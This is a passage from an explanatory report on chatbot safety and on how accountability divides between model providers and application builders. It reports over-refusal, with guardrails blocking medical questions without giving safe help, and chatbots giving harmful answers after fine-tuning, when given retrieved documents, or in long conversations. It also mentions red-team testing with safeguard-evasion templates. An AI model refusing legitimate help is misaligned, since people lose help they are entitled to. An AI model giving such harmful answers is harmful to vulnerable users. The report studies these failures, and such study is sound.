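| Toy | 200,000 | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |

The toy causes a hundredth of the adult chatbot's total harm, but five times as much harm per user. A provider that ranked applications by total harm would spend almost nothing on toys, and parents could reasonably object. The nurse's tool causes 300 times as much harm per user as the adult chatbot because nurses ask so often, and the harm falls on their patients.

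Different safeguards reduce different parts of the formula. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat cut the number of young users, and Bing's five-turn cap cut users' exposure to long conversations. OpenAI's retraining lowered the failure rate, while Nolla's reviewing doctors can reduce the harm from a failure by catching it early. The best safeguard depends on what the application is for. A toymaker can block every question about medicine with little loss to the child, but the same block would make a hospital's tool for nurses pointless.

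An average can hide rare disasters, since thousands of small errors can add up to the same total as one death. Garcia-Lorite and Merino also warn that a limited number of test runs may never produce the rarest replies. The assumption of an equal failure rate may not hold either, because builders often change the model or the information it receives.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, March 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying how people will use it. They give the example of an email that urges an employee to open an attachment before a deadline. This could be ordinary office mail, but if the attachment contains malware, it is a phishing email meant to trick the employee. The model writes the email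 without access to the attachment, so it could avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences against misuse outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. They also think misuse is easier to detect afterwards, because an investigator can examine hundreds of requests from one account together. The painkiller question raises a similar problem, since the model often lacks the one fact it needs to decide how to answer.

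Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they accept some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so models should refuse to make them. They also agree that studying the model itself makes sense when the danger is wrong medical or legal advice. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then withdrew it because a model can't detect whether the person pictured consented. A provider can still block all nude images, as many do, but this also blocks legitimate ones.

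Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that May in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, agreeing with many of their points but arguing that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that choosing between them takes skill.

The case for acting at the source is clearest when a provider publishes a model's weights and so loses control over its use. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child abuse imagery. One remedy is to remove dangerous material from the training data. Early evidence suggests this works better against complex abilities, such as helping develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Filtering the data can also remove useful abilities, and the data sets are so large that a provider can't be sure it has found all the dangerous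 material.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since conceded that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they still prefer to strengthen the defences of hospitals, schools and other likely targets, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* also agrees with many criticisms of focusing on models. It argues that making each component less hazardous may not reduce harm, because harm often comes from how people and components interact.

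The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, and much of their disagreement can be resolved by asking whether any legitimate application needs the output. No legitimate application needs sexual images of children, so the provider should prevent the model from generating them. Nurses need information about drug doses, so the model has to be able to provide it, and the application has to control when it does. Detailed knowledge of weapons is a harder case because a few laboratories need it, but the possible harm is large enough to justify withholding it from nearly everyone.

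Safeguards in the model can also protect users when a builder adds none of its own. A careless toymaker could presumably build a product as quickly as PIRG's testers built their simulated teddy bear. But these safeguards help only if they still work after the builder's changes.

### What fine-tuning does to safety

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples from one field or task, such as medical questions. Research since 2023 has shown that it can weaken a model's safety training even when the examples are harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites studies in which just 100 harmless examples severely damaged safety. According to *DataShield* (2026), the fine-tuned model can still recognise harmful requests but is more compliant overall. This may be because ordinary training examples nearly always show a question followed by a helpful answer.

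*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 risky medical questions, with another model judging the answers. The questions covered topics such as overdoses and drug interactions, often in plausible clinical language. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model from Meta, gave unsafe answers 1.6% of the time. One medical version did so 4.8% of the time, but another, UltraMedical, did so 61.2% of the time. Nearly half of UltraMedical's answers contained harmful guidance that someone could act on.

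Li and colleagues also tested separate guardrail models, which block unsafe requests or answers. These prevented some failures but often left the user without safe help. Refusing without offering help is a poor response in medicine, because someone who asks about a dangerous combination of drugs needs a warning and may need urgent care.

Other tests have found much smaller effects. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three small models on healthcare, law and finance in 216 runs, then gave them 200 harmful requests. In the models that had safety training, the share of requests they fulfilled rose by only 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest average rise was 10.3 points, for Google's Gemma-2 2B after medical training. Fine-tuning mainly hurt factual accuracy, though the effect varied by model. Gemma lost 5.6 to 6.9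 points on a test of common misconceptions after training on healthcare or finance, while a Llama model gained about two after training on law or finance.

Paramkusham trained only a small add-on, less than 0.5% of each model's size, and used general harmful requests instead of medical ones. Either difference could explain why the effects were smaller than UltraMedical's. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts in the hospital simulation and found no significant overall safety benefit. A builder therefore can't assume that a medical model is safer, or predict how much a particular round of fine-tuning will reduce safety.

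Repairing the damage is also difficult. When Paramkusham mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, the models fulfilled 9.6 percentage points more of the harmful requests on average. Measurements of the damage can also be wrong. Paramkusham's scoring software identified refusals by phrases such as "I can't" but at first missed those with a curly apostrophe. It therefore counted many of one model's refusals as harmful answers, which made the model's safety appear to drop sharply.

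A builder can inherit these problems without doing any fine-tuning. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations may reuse fine-tuned models from public websites without repeating the original safety training. The original developer's safety scores then come from a different model from the one these organisations are using.

### Retrieved documents and long instructions

Many customer-service chatbots connect a model to documents, which leaves the model's weights unchanged but can still affect its safety. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight models became markedly less safe with the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without them and 9.2% with them.

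The documents accounted for only part of the increase. An and colleagues found no harmful answer in 94.7% of the sets of paragraphs, yet Llama-3-8B gave unsafe replies to 7.9% of the questions with harmless sets. It sometimes misused harmless facts, for example by turning an article about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. It also added its own knowledge despite instructions to use only the documents.

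*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separated the possible causes by putting 346 harmful questions to five open-weight models under four conditions and measuring how often they gave the correct, and therefore potentially dangerous, answer.

| Model | No documents | A document contains the answer | Documents only on the same topic | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
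| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

All the documents came from Wikipedia, so even an ordinary encyclopedia can supply answers that a model would otherwise withhold or not know. Three safety classifiers then judged by majority vote whether the replies were harmful. Documents that were only on the same topic made Qwen clearly less safe and Phi slightly less safe, while the other three models stayed near or below their usual rates of harmful replies. This result only partly supports An and colleagues. They counted a document as harmful only if two classifiers agreed, so some of their "harmless" paragraphs may have contained part of an answer.

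Qwen was the third-safest of the five models without documents but the least safe with relevant ones. A builder who chose it for its safety score without documents could have made a bad choice. The models gave the safest results with unrelated documents, but partly because they replied that the information was missing. A builder can't rely on these refusals, since they may disappear when someone adds a new page to the collection.

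Both studies used openly harmful questions and left out the filters that a real product would probably have. A city chatbot that can search only pages about business permits is unlikely to find anything dangerous. The results matter more for a health or security product, whose documents may contain what a malicious user wants.

There is less evidence about long system prompts. Goh and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 showing that small changes to a system prompt, or to its length, can make a model less safe. Length is probably not the whole explanation, since unrelated documents did not make Indira Saravanan and Fraser's models more harmful. Adding safety instructions isn't a dependable remedy. When Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly, violations among the least safe models fell only modestly.

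### Testing a whole application

Singapore's method starts with the harms that matter to a particular organisation. Goh and colleagues recommend using laws and published frameworks to list the risks, deciding which ones the organisation can accept, and checking the list with its legal, product and technical staff. A company that makes aircraft parts may worry little about hateful language but a lot about wrong measurements, while the developer of a companion app may have the opposite priorities.

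The agency chose three groups of risks for government chatbots:

- offensive or harmful content
- specialised advice on law, money or health, which people may trust too much because it comes from the government
- political content, which could make the public service seem biased

It also divided some risks by severity, so that an insulting stereotype counts for less than a call for violence. Tests that don't suit an application are skipped. A chatbot that teaches biology, for instance, has to discuss medical subjects and shouldn't be penalized for it.

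The testers then wrote prompts, each aimed at one risk. They varied the wording and included Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, because a filter built mainly on American text may miss a local insult. They put 1,600 basic prompts into templates that people use to get around safeguards, which produced 33,600 harder ones.

The testers sent the prompts to the whole application and judged only what came back, as a user would. This tests the model, system prompt, documents and filters together, but it doesn't show which of them caused a failure. The score is the share of responses that were safe. Ordinary safety classifiers can miss failures that depend on the application, so the testers also used a language model to judge whether the chatbot refused when it should have.

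The agency tested two public-facing chatbots before launch. They responded quite differently to the same kinds of prompts because their configurations and contexts differed. The tests also revealed risks that the teams could then fix. Goh and colleagues did not publish the scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was or how much the fixes helped.

The tests have no universal pass mark. A poor score may be tolerable if users have to log in, and a perfect score doesn't prove that an application is safe. The tests also don't measure usefulness, so a chatbot that refused every request could score very well.

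Counting every refusal as safe can also be a mistake. Goh and colleagues suggest that a company might want its refund chatbot to avoid replying to messages about self-harm because of liability. The chatbot shouldn't try to counsel the user, but it should still give a helpline number, and a good test would require one. The pilot also left out multi-turn conversations, which Goh and colleagues planned to add later, so it would probably have missed the failures that appeared in Bing and Kumma after long exchanges.

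### Why a provider cannot test every use

Garcia-Lorite and Merino stress that test results apply only to a particular model, prompt and configuration. They consider it infeasible to test even one task exhaustively, because people can phrase the same request in so many ways. If a provider's model supported 100,000 applications that each changed once a week, running Singapore's harder prompts after every change would take about 175 billion requests a year.

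There are other obstacles besides cost. The documents and filters may sit on the builder's own servers, where the provider can't see them, and the builder can change its system prompt within hours. The provider also often doesn't know the right answer. It can't grade a response to the painkiller question without knowing whether the user is a nurse or a child. Indira Saravanan and Fraser make the same point about a trained intelligence officer, a layperson and a schoolchild, who would each need a separate assessment.

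A provider can still test the most common setups. It could ask each model the same risky questions with and without retrieved documents, after typical fine-tuning, and in hour-long conversations with a simulated child, then publish the results. A toymaker could use those results to rule out an unsuitable model before building anything, though it would still have to test the finished toy.

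## How accountability is divided between model providers and application builders

Model providers and application builders depend partly on each other to make a chatbot safe, because a provider cannot test every product built on its model and a builder cannot retrain a model it rents. Guidance from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, assigns each company the risks it can address. In practice, providers' contracts pass much of the work and the legal cost to builders. New EU rules will let an injured person claim against either company, while US courts are still deciding how to divide the blame.

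### The Berkeley principle

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) offers voluntary guidance, mainly to companies that train large models. Under this guidance, a company should take on a safety task if it has the information or capability to do something useful, could develop that capability, or is much better placed than the other companies involved.

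The words about developing a capability prevent a company from using ignorance as an excuse when it could easily have found out. A provider may not know that a builder makes toys, but it could ask at sign-up. When PIRG tested five providers, only Anthropic did.

Under the profile, providers handle tests that need access to the model or its training data. They also guard against foreseeable misuse and tell builders about the model's limits and past incidents. Builders manage the risks of their own setting, ask the provider for any information they lack, and report serious faults that could affect other builders. A builder that fine-tunes a model should consider following the guidance for providers too, because the new version may have capabilities the original lacked.

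Responsibility for the talking bear Kumma divides fairly clearly. OpenAI knew that safety training could weaken in long conversations, so it was responsible for working on the weakness and warning application builders. FoloToy, the bear's maker, was responsible for testing long conversations or cutting them short, because it knew how children would use the toy.

The principle works less well when neither company has all the relevant information. If a medical chatbot gives a dangerous answer, the builder can't inspect the training data to find out why, and the provider can't tell whether the user was a nurse or a patient. The profile recommends that they share information, but providers treat much of their training data as a trade secret, and a builder may hesitate to report its own failures to a supplier that can suspend its access.

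Dividing accountability between the model provider and the application builder leaves a gap when both could act, because each may rely on the other to do it. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 harmful replies, and each company has a filter that catches 90% of them. If the filters fail independently, about ten replies reach users. If each company leaves the filtering to the other, all 1,000 reach users.

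Sometimes the company that discovers a problem in a model can't correct the model itself. A small builder may find that the model it uses handles suicidal users badly but be unable to retrain it. The builder can add a filter, change supplier or withdraw the product. If it can't afford any of these, the profile gives it no way to make the provider act.

### What providers' contracts require

Three sets of terms show how providers divide accountability with application builders. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* dates from 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) date from March. The table also draws on OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts with business customers.

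| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses | A licensed professional must be involved in tailored advice that requires a licence, and a person must review high-stakes actions | A qualified person must review advice or decisions about an individual first, with a few exceptions | No clinical use or medical advice |
| Products for minors | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed with safeguards | Banned, including products minors are likely to use |
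| Telling users they are talking to AI | No general rule in the usage policies | Required in every consumer chatbot | No general rule in these terms |
| Monitoring | Monitors use and may audit builders that serve minors | Monitors use and periodically audits builders that serve minors | Logs paid users' prompts and replies for a limited time to detect violations |
| Claims by injured people | Builder covers claims related to its application (May 2025 contract) | Builder covers claims related to its inputs or to breaches of certain terms | Not covered in these terms |

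All three leave the builder to decide whether the model suits its product. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* says that builders control the design, users and content of their products, so they are "best positioned to address risks specific to your deployment". This argument is sound for risks that come from the product, but it hardly covers faults in the model itself.

Anthropic's rule on high-risk uses is the most detailed. A chatbot can explain how a painkiller works, but if it recommends a dose for a particular patient, a qualified person must review the recommendation before the patient receives it. Anthropic's earlier *Usage policy update* limited such requirements to output that consumers see, but the current policy also covers decisions about people who may never use the chatbot, such as applicants for a loan or a job.

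These rules would exclude some products that regulators allow. In the later stages of Nolla's pilot in Utah, doctors check acne prescriptions only after the AI has issued them, which would not meet Anthropic's requirement that review come first. Google's terms would exclude the product altogether. OpenAI can grant exceptions to approved partners. OpenAI's own ChatGPT Health suggests how soon a user should see a doctor. A builder offering the same service might have to involve a licensed professional or argue that this advice needs no licence.

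For products that serve children, OpenAI and Anthropic suggest similar safeguards, including filters, monitoring and age checks. Anthropic may also supply a child-safety system prompt, which it warns can fail. OpenAI tells builders not to process the personal data of children under 13 unless they first set up zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep the data. This protects children's privacy but makes it harder for OpenAI to check later what a product told a child.

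Anthropic requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but not to name the model they use. A parent can therefore know that a toy uses AI without knowing which company to complain to about its answers.

### How providers enforce their terms

Providers mostly enforce their terms by monitoring use and cutting off access. Anthropic can also warn a builder or slow its service. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* require builders to answer reasonable questions about who they are and how they use the model. If one person is misusing a builder's product, OpenAI's 2025 contract lets OpenAI ask the builder to suspend that person's account, and suspend it directly if the builder delays.

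OpenAI used to check applications before launch. According to the changelog in its policies, it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022 and stopped requiring them to register their applications that November, relying on monitoring instead. Reviewing every application would now be a huge task, but reviewing only toys and medical products would be much easier.

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required intermediaries to get its approval before giving other companies direct access to its models. This could stop a suspended toymaker such as FoloToy from regaining access through an intermediary. But ordinary applications don't need this approval, and a suspended builder could still open an account under another name.

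Contracts also determine who pays when someone sues. An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's costs if a third party makes a claim against it. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement required the builder to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to the builder's application. OpenAI indemnified the builder only against intellectual property claims, such as one that the service infringed a copyright. A newer version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

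The indemnity Anthropic requires from builders looks narrower, since a builder that follows the rules doesn't automatically have to cover every claim about its product. But the builder must cover claims related to what its users type, and almost every chatbot reply responds to something a user typed. Anthropic, too, protects builders only against intellectual-property claims, a limit that doesn't apply to the builder's indemnity. Anthropic's indemnity therefore wouldn't cover a toymaker sued over a child's injury.

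Both contracts generally cap other liability between the companies at what the builder paid in the previous 12 months, and both exclude lost profits in most cases. If a toymaker spends $5,000 a year on a model and loses $2 million in sales because the model proves unsafe, it could usually recover no more than $5,000, even with a good claim for breach of contract.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) encourage caution by withdrawing a builder's indemnity against copyright and similar claims if the builder disables or ignores relevant safety features. A provider could similarly cover some injury claims against builders that keep its safeguards on and pass an agreed test. This would cost the provider money, but it would give careful builders a reward they don't get now.

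### When the provider can't cut off access

A provider that publishes a model's weights loses its main means of enforcement. As Barrett and colleagues point out, the provider can't in practice shut down systems that others have built with those weights. It can sue a company that breaks the licence, but it has to find that company first.

Copies of a model also multiply as developers fine-tune new models from them. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, started with 2,975 models used in applications on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They found another 106,236 related models by tracing which models developers had fine-tuned from others. These related models don't change when the provider corrects its own copy.

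Under the Berkeley principle, more of an open-weight provider's responsibility therefore comes before release, while it can still change or withhold the model. The profile recommends releasing such models in stages or giving limited access first. The provider could also fine-tune the model on ordinary data, as builders will, and check whether its safety training still works.

After release, the builder or deployer alone has to do the monitoring, updating and withdrawal that a provider could otherwise share. That is reasonable for a hospital with its own technical staff, but a two-person toy company may choose the same model because it is free, with little idea of how much work it requires.

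### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act turns part of this division into law. It defines a provider as anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the market, so OpenAI can be the provider of a model while a toymaker is the provider of the system inside its toy.

Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training content. They must also give builders enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties. The information includes the type and origin of the training data, though not the data itself. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

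These duties solve part of the information problem. They give builders a legal basis for asking about a model's known limits, but an ordinary builder has no duty to tell the provider who its users are. The Act exempts many open-source models from the documentation duties, but not those that pose systemic risk.

A builder that changes a model substantially can also take on the duties of a model provider. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold keeps small companies from inheriting duties meant for large ones, but computing power is a poor measure of risk. Fine-tuning that uses a tiny fraction of that amount can badly damage a model's safety training.

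Separate rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a company becomes the provider of such a system if it substantially modifies the system, puts its own name on it, or adapts an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then give the new one information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. A ban on high-risk use in a provider's terms can therefore limit its legal duties as well as discourage misuse.

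Organisations that use high-risk systems have duties of their own. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep logs for at least six months, and suspend use and report if they find a serious risk. The July 2026 amendment that introduced the nudification ban also postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

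Most companion and customer-service chatbots are probably not high-risk under the Act. For these chatbots, the main duty is to make clear that users are talking to AI. That duty falls on the provider of the chatbot system, which is usually the application builder.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act sets duties but does not itself provide compensation for injured people. EU product liability law, which dates from 1985, provides it without requiring the injured person to prove that the maker was careless. The new version of that law applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It takes effect through national laws, so claimants in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

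The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software supplied non-commercially, but a company that puts such software in a commercial product can still be liable for that product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the intended users, so they should expect a chatbot in a teddy bear for small children to be safer than one for office work.

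*Law at the Speed of AI* says that the Directive extends strict liability to makers of defective components. If a faulty model makes a toy unsafe, a harmed child's family can claim full compensation from either the toymaker or the company that supplied the model. The toymaker can't avoid liability by blaming the model, but the model's provider has a defence if the defect came from the toy's design.

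A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, then supplies it to others, counts as its manufacturer. Unless product-safety law sets a different test, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product in a way the original maker didn't foresee and creates or increases a hazard. Fine-tuning that destroys a model's safety training could qualify even if it uses little computing power. But a provider that sells fine-tuning as a service can hardly claim that it didn't foresee such a change.

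Claimants will also find it easier to get evidence. If they have a plausible case, a court can order a company to disclose relevant documents and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. This should help a family that has no access to either company's internal records.

The Directive covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries the agent causes, even if the company is not at fault, but not for lost money. The Directive would therefore not cover the loss in the Air Canada case.

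It's also unclear how far the Directive covers harmful chatbot answers. Its introduction states that information is not a product. In the *Krone* case in 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice decided that printing wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's maker could compare a bad answer to the newspaper's advice. A claimant could reply that the software that produced the answer is a product, and that its failure to recognise a suicidal user is a defect.

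The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were split in October 2026 over whether to revive liability rules for AI. A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

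### US law

The United States has no equivalent directive, so plaintiffs mostly rely on three older kinds of law. One is product liability, which lets them sue the maker of the finished product and sometimes the maker of a component, as Garcia did with Google. The outcome depends heavily on whether the court treats the chatbot as a product.

Negligence depends on whether each company took reasonable care against harm it could foresee. A published warning can therefore count against both the model provider and the application builder. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can fail in long conversations, so it could hardly call such a failure unforeseeable, and a toymaker that used its model and ignored the admission would look careless too. A jury can usually assign each company a percentage of the blame.

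Under consumer protection law, a toymaker that advertises a bear as safe for toddlers is accountable for that claim, even if it believed the model provider's assurances. The provider faces more legal risk if it made its own public safety claims, as the eight states allege OpenAI did about ChatGPT.

The rule on who pays matters most when one company has no money. Suppose a child's losses come to $1 million, and a court finds the application builder 70% to blame and the model provider 30%.

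| Rule | Builder can pay | Builder is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Each company owes only its own share | Builder pays $700,000, provider $300,000 | Provider pays $300,000, family loses $700,000 |
| Family can claim everything from either | Builder finally pays $700,000, provider $300,000 | Provider pays $1 million |
| Family can claim everything from either, and the builder has indemnified the provider | Builder finally pays $1 million | Provider pays $1 million |

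US states differ on whether the model provider and the application builder each owe only their own share of the damages, while the EU Directive lets the family claim the full amount from either. Bankruptcy is a realistic danger, since Character Technologies went bankrupt in 2026 and many toymakers are much smaller. A builder's promise to indemnify the provider is also worth little if the builder can't pay.

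Few US laws expressly divide responsibility between model providers and application builders. California's SB 243 places its duties on the operator of a companion chatbot. Another California law, in force since January 2026, bars companies from blaming the AI itself for harm but still allows them to blame each other.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for defects. A deployer would be liable as a developer mainly if it substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it.

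*Law at the Speed of AI* describes *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* as a test of whether existing laws can hold AI companies accountable after the fact. But the case concerns models and agents that OpenAI itself operated, so it may not settle much about how accountable a provider is when its customer runs the product.

### How each company can blame the next

Accountability is harder to divide when the supply chain is longer. A bank may buy a chatbot from a vendor that rents the model from a second company, which fine-tuned it from a third company's model. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites work by Cobbe and colleagues on the "accountability horizon", the limit of what a company can see in its supply chain. A company can't see past the suppliers and customers it deals with directly, so the bank can question its vendor but may not know that the other two companies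 exist.

Ma and colleagues collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face and found that only 2,008 listed the models they used. At first, the researchers could match only 308 to any training data. Many applications on Hugging Face are presumably experiments, and a bank should keep better records. But a victim has no contract with any of the suppliers and will often know even less than these researchers could find out.

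*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes "accountability fragmentation" among the companies that supply an AI system. Each company adds risks, often keeps what it knows confidential, and may not recognise the risks it has created. The organisation at the end of the chain is then supposed to manage risks that nobody has told it about. For example, the eating disorder charity NEDA and its vendor still disagree about whether NEDA knew that its chatbot, Tessa, could generate new answers.

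Testing can make the dispute over who is accountable worse. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that current tests examine the model or the finished application but miss the components between them and how they interact. After a failure, the model provider can show that its model scored well, the company that supplied the documents or filter can show that its part worked as designed, and both may be right.

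*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register of who holds each layer of a system, from computing hardware to logs. The register would help a victim find the right companies, though it wouldn't prove which one was at fault. The paper also warns that naming a builder as the system's owner doesn't by itself make the builder responsible for layers it can't control.

### Upstream, downstream or shared

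The best argument for placing most of the responsibility on model providers is that one provider can fix a fault for thousands of products. The provider knows the model best, has the staff to study it, and can usually afford to compensate people who are harmed. If a model encourages suicidal users to harm themselves, it makes little sense for every toymaker and support desk to discover this separately. Providers could also spread the cost of injuries across all their customers through slightly higher prices.

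Providers would probably respond to heavy liability by refusing risky customers. Google already bars customers from using its models in products for minors, which may protect some children but also excludes companies that would build reading tutors responsibly. A provider might also train its model to refuse questions about drug doses that nurses need answered.

Those who favor putting most of the responsibility on the deployer can argue that it chose to offer the chatbot, knows its users and can switch it off. Victims also know who the deployer is. Moffatt could claim against Air Canada without finding out who had built the chatbot, and a rule that made customers claim against an unknown software supplier would leave most small losses uncompensated. Liability also gives the deployer a reason to demand better terms and test results from its suppliers.

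An airline or a large bank that is held liable for a chatbot's harm can press the provider to fix the model. A charity or small toymaker can't negotiate with OpenAI, can't repair the model and may not survive one serious lawsuit. If only deployers were liable, a provider could keep selling a flawed model while its customers went bankrupt.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* supports dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This approach is close to the Berkeley principle and fits the evidence best, since many of the failures had more than one cause. But companies can spend years arguing over each one's share of responsibility, which is too long for a family with medical bills to wait.

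The EU lets an injured person claim full compensation from either the model provider or the application builder, and the two companies then divide the cost. This seems the fairest arrangement for injuries, because the companies are better able than the victim to trace the fault and to bear the risk that one of them can't pay. It may be excessive for a wrong answer about an airfare, where claiming against the company that deployed the chatbot is simpler and usually enough.

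Shared liability also gives both companies a reason to prevent harm, but an indemnity can remove the provider's. If a toymaker has promised to cover all claims about its bear and can afford to, the provider may pay nothing even when its model caused most of the harm. Legislators who want providers to keep improving their models could forbid them from making builders pay for defects in the model, at least when the builders are small and had no chance to negotiate.
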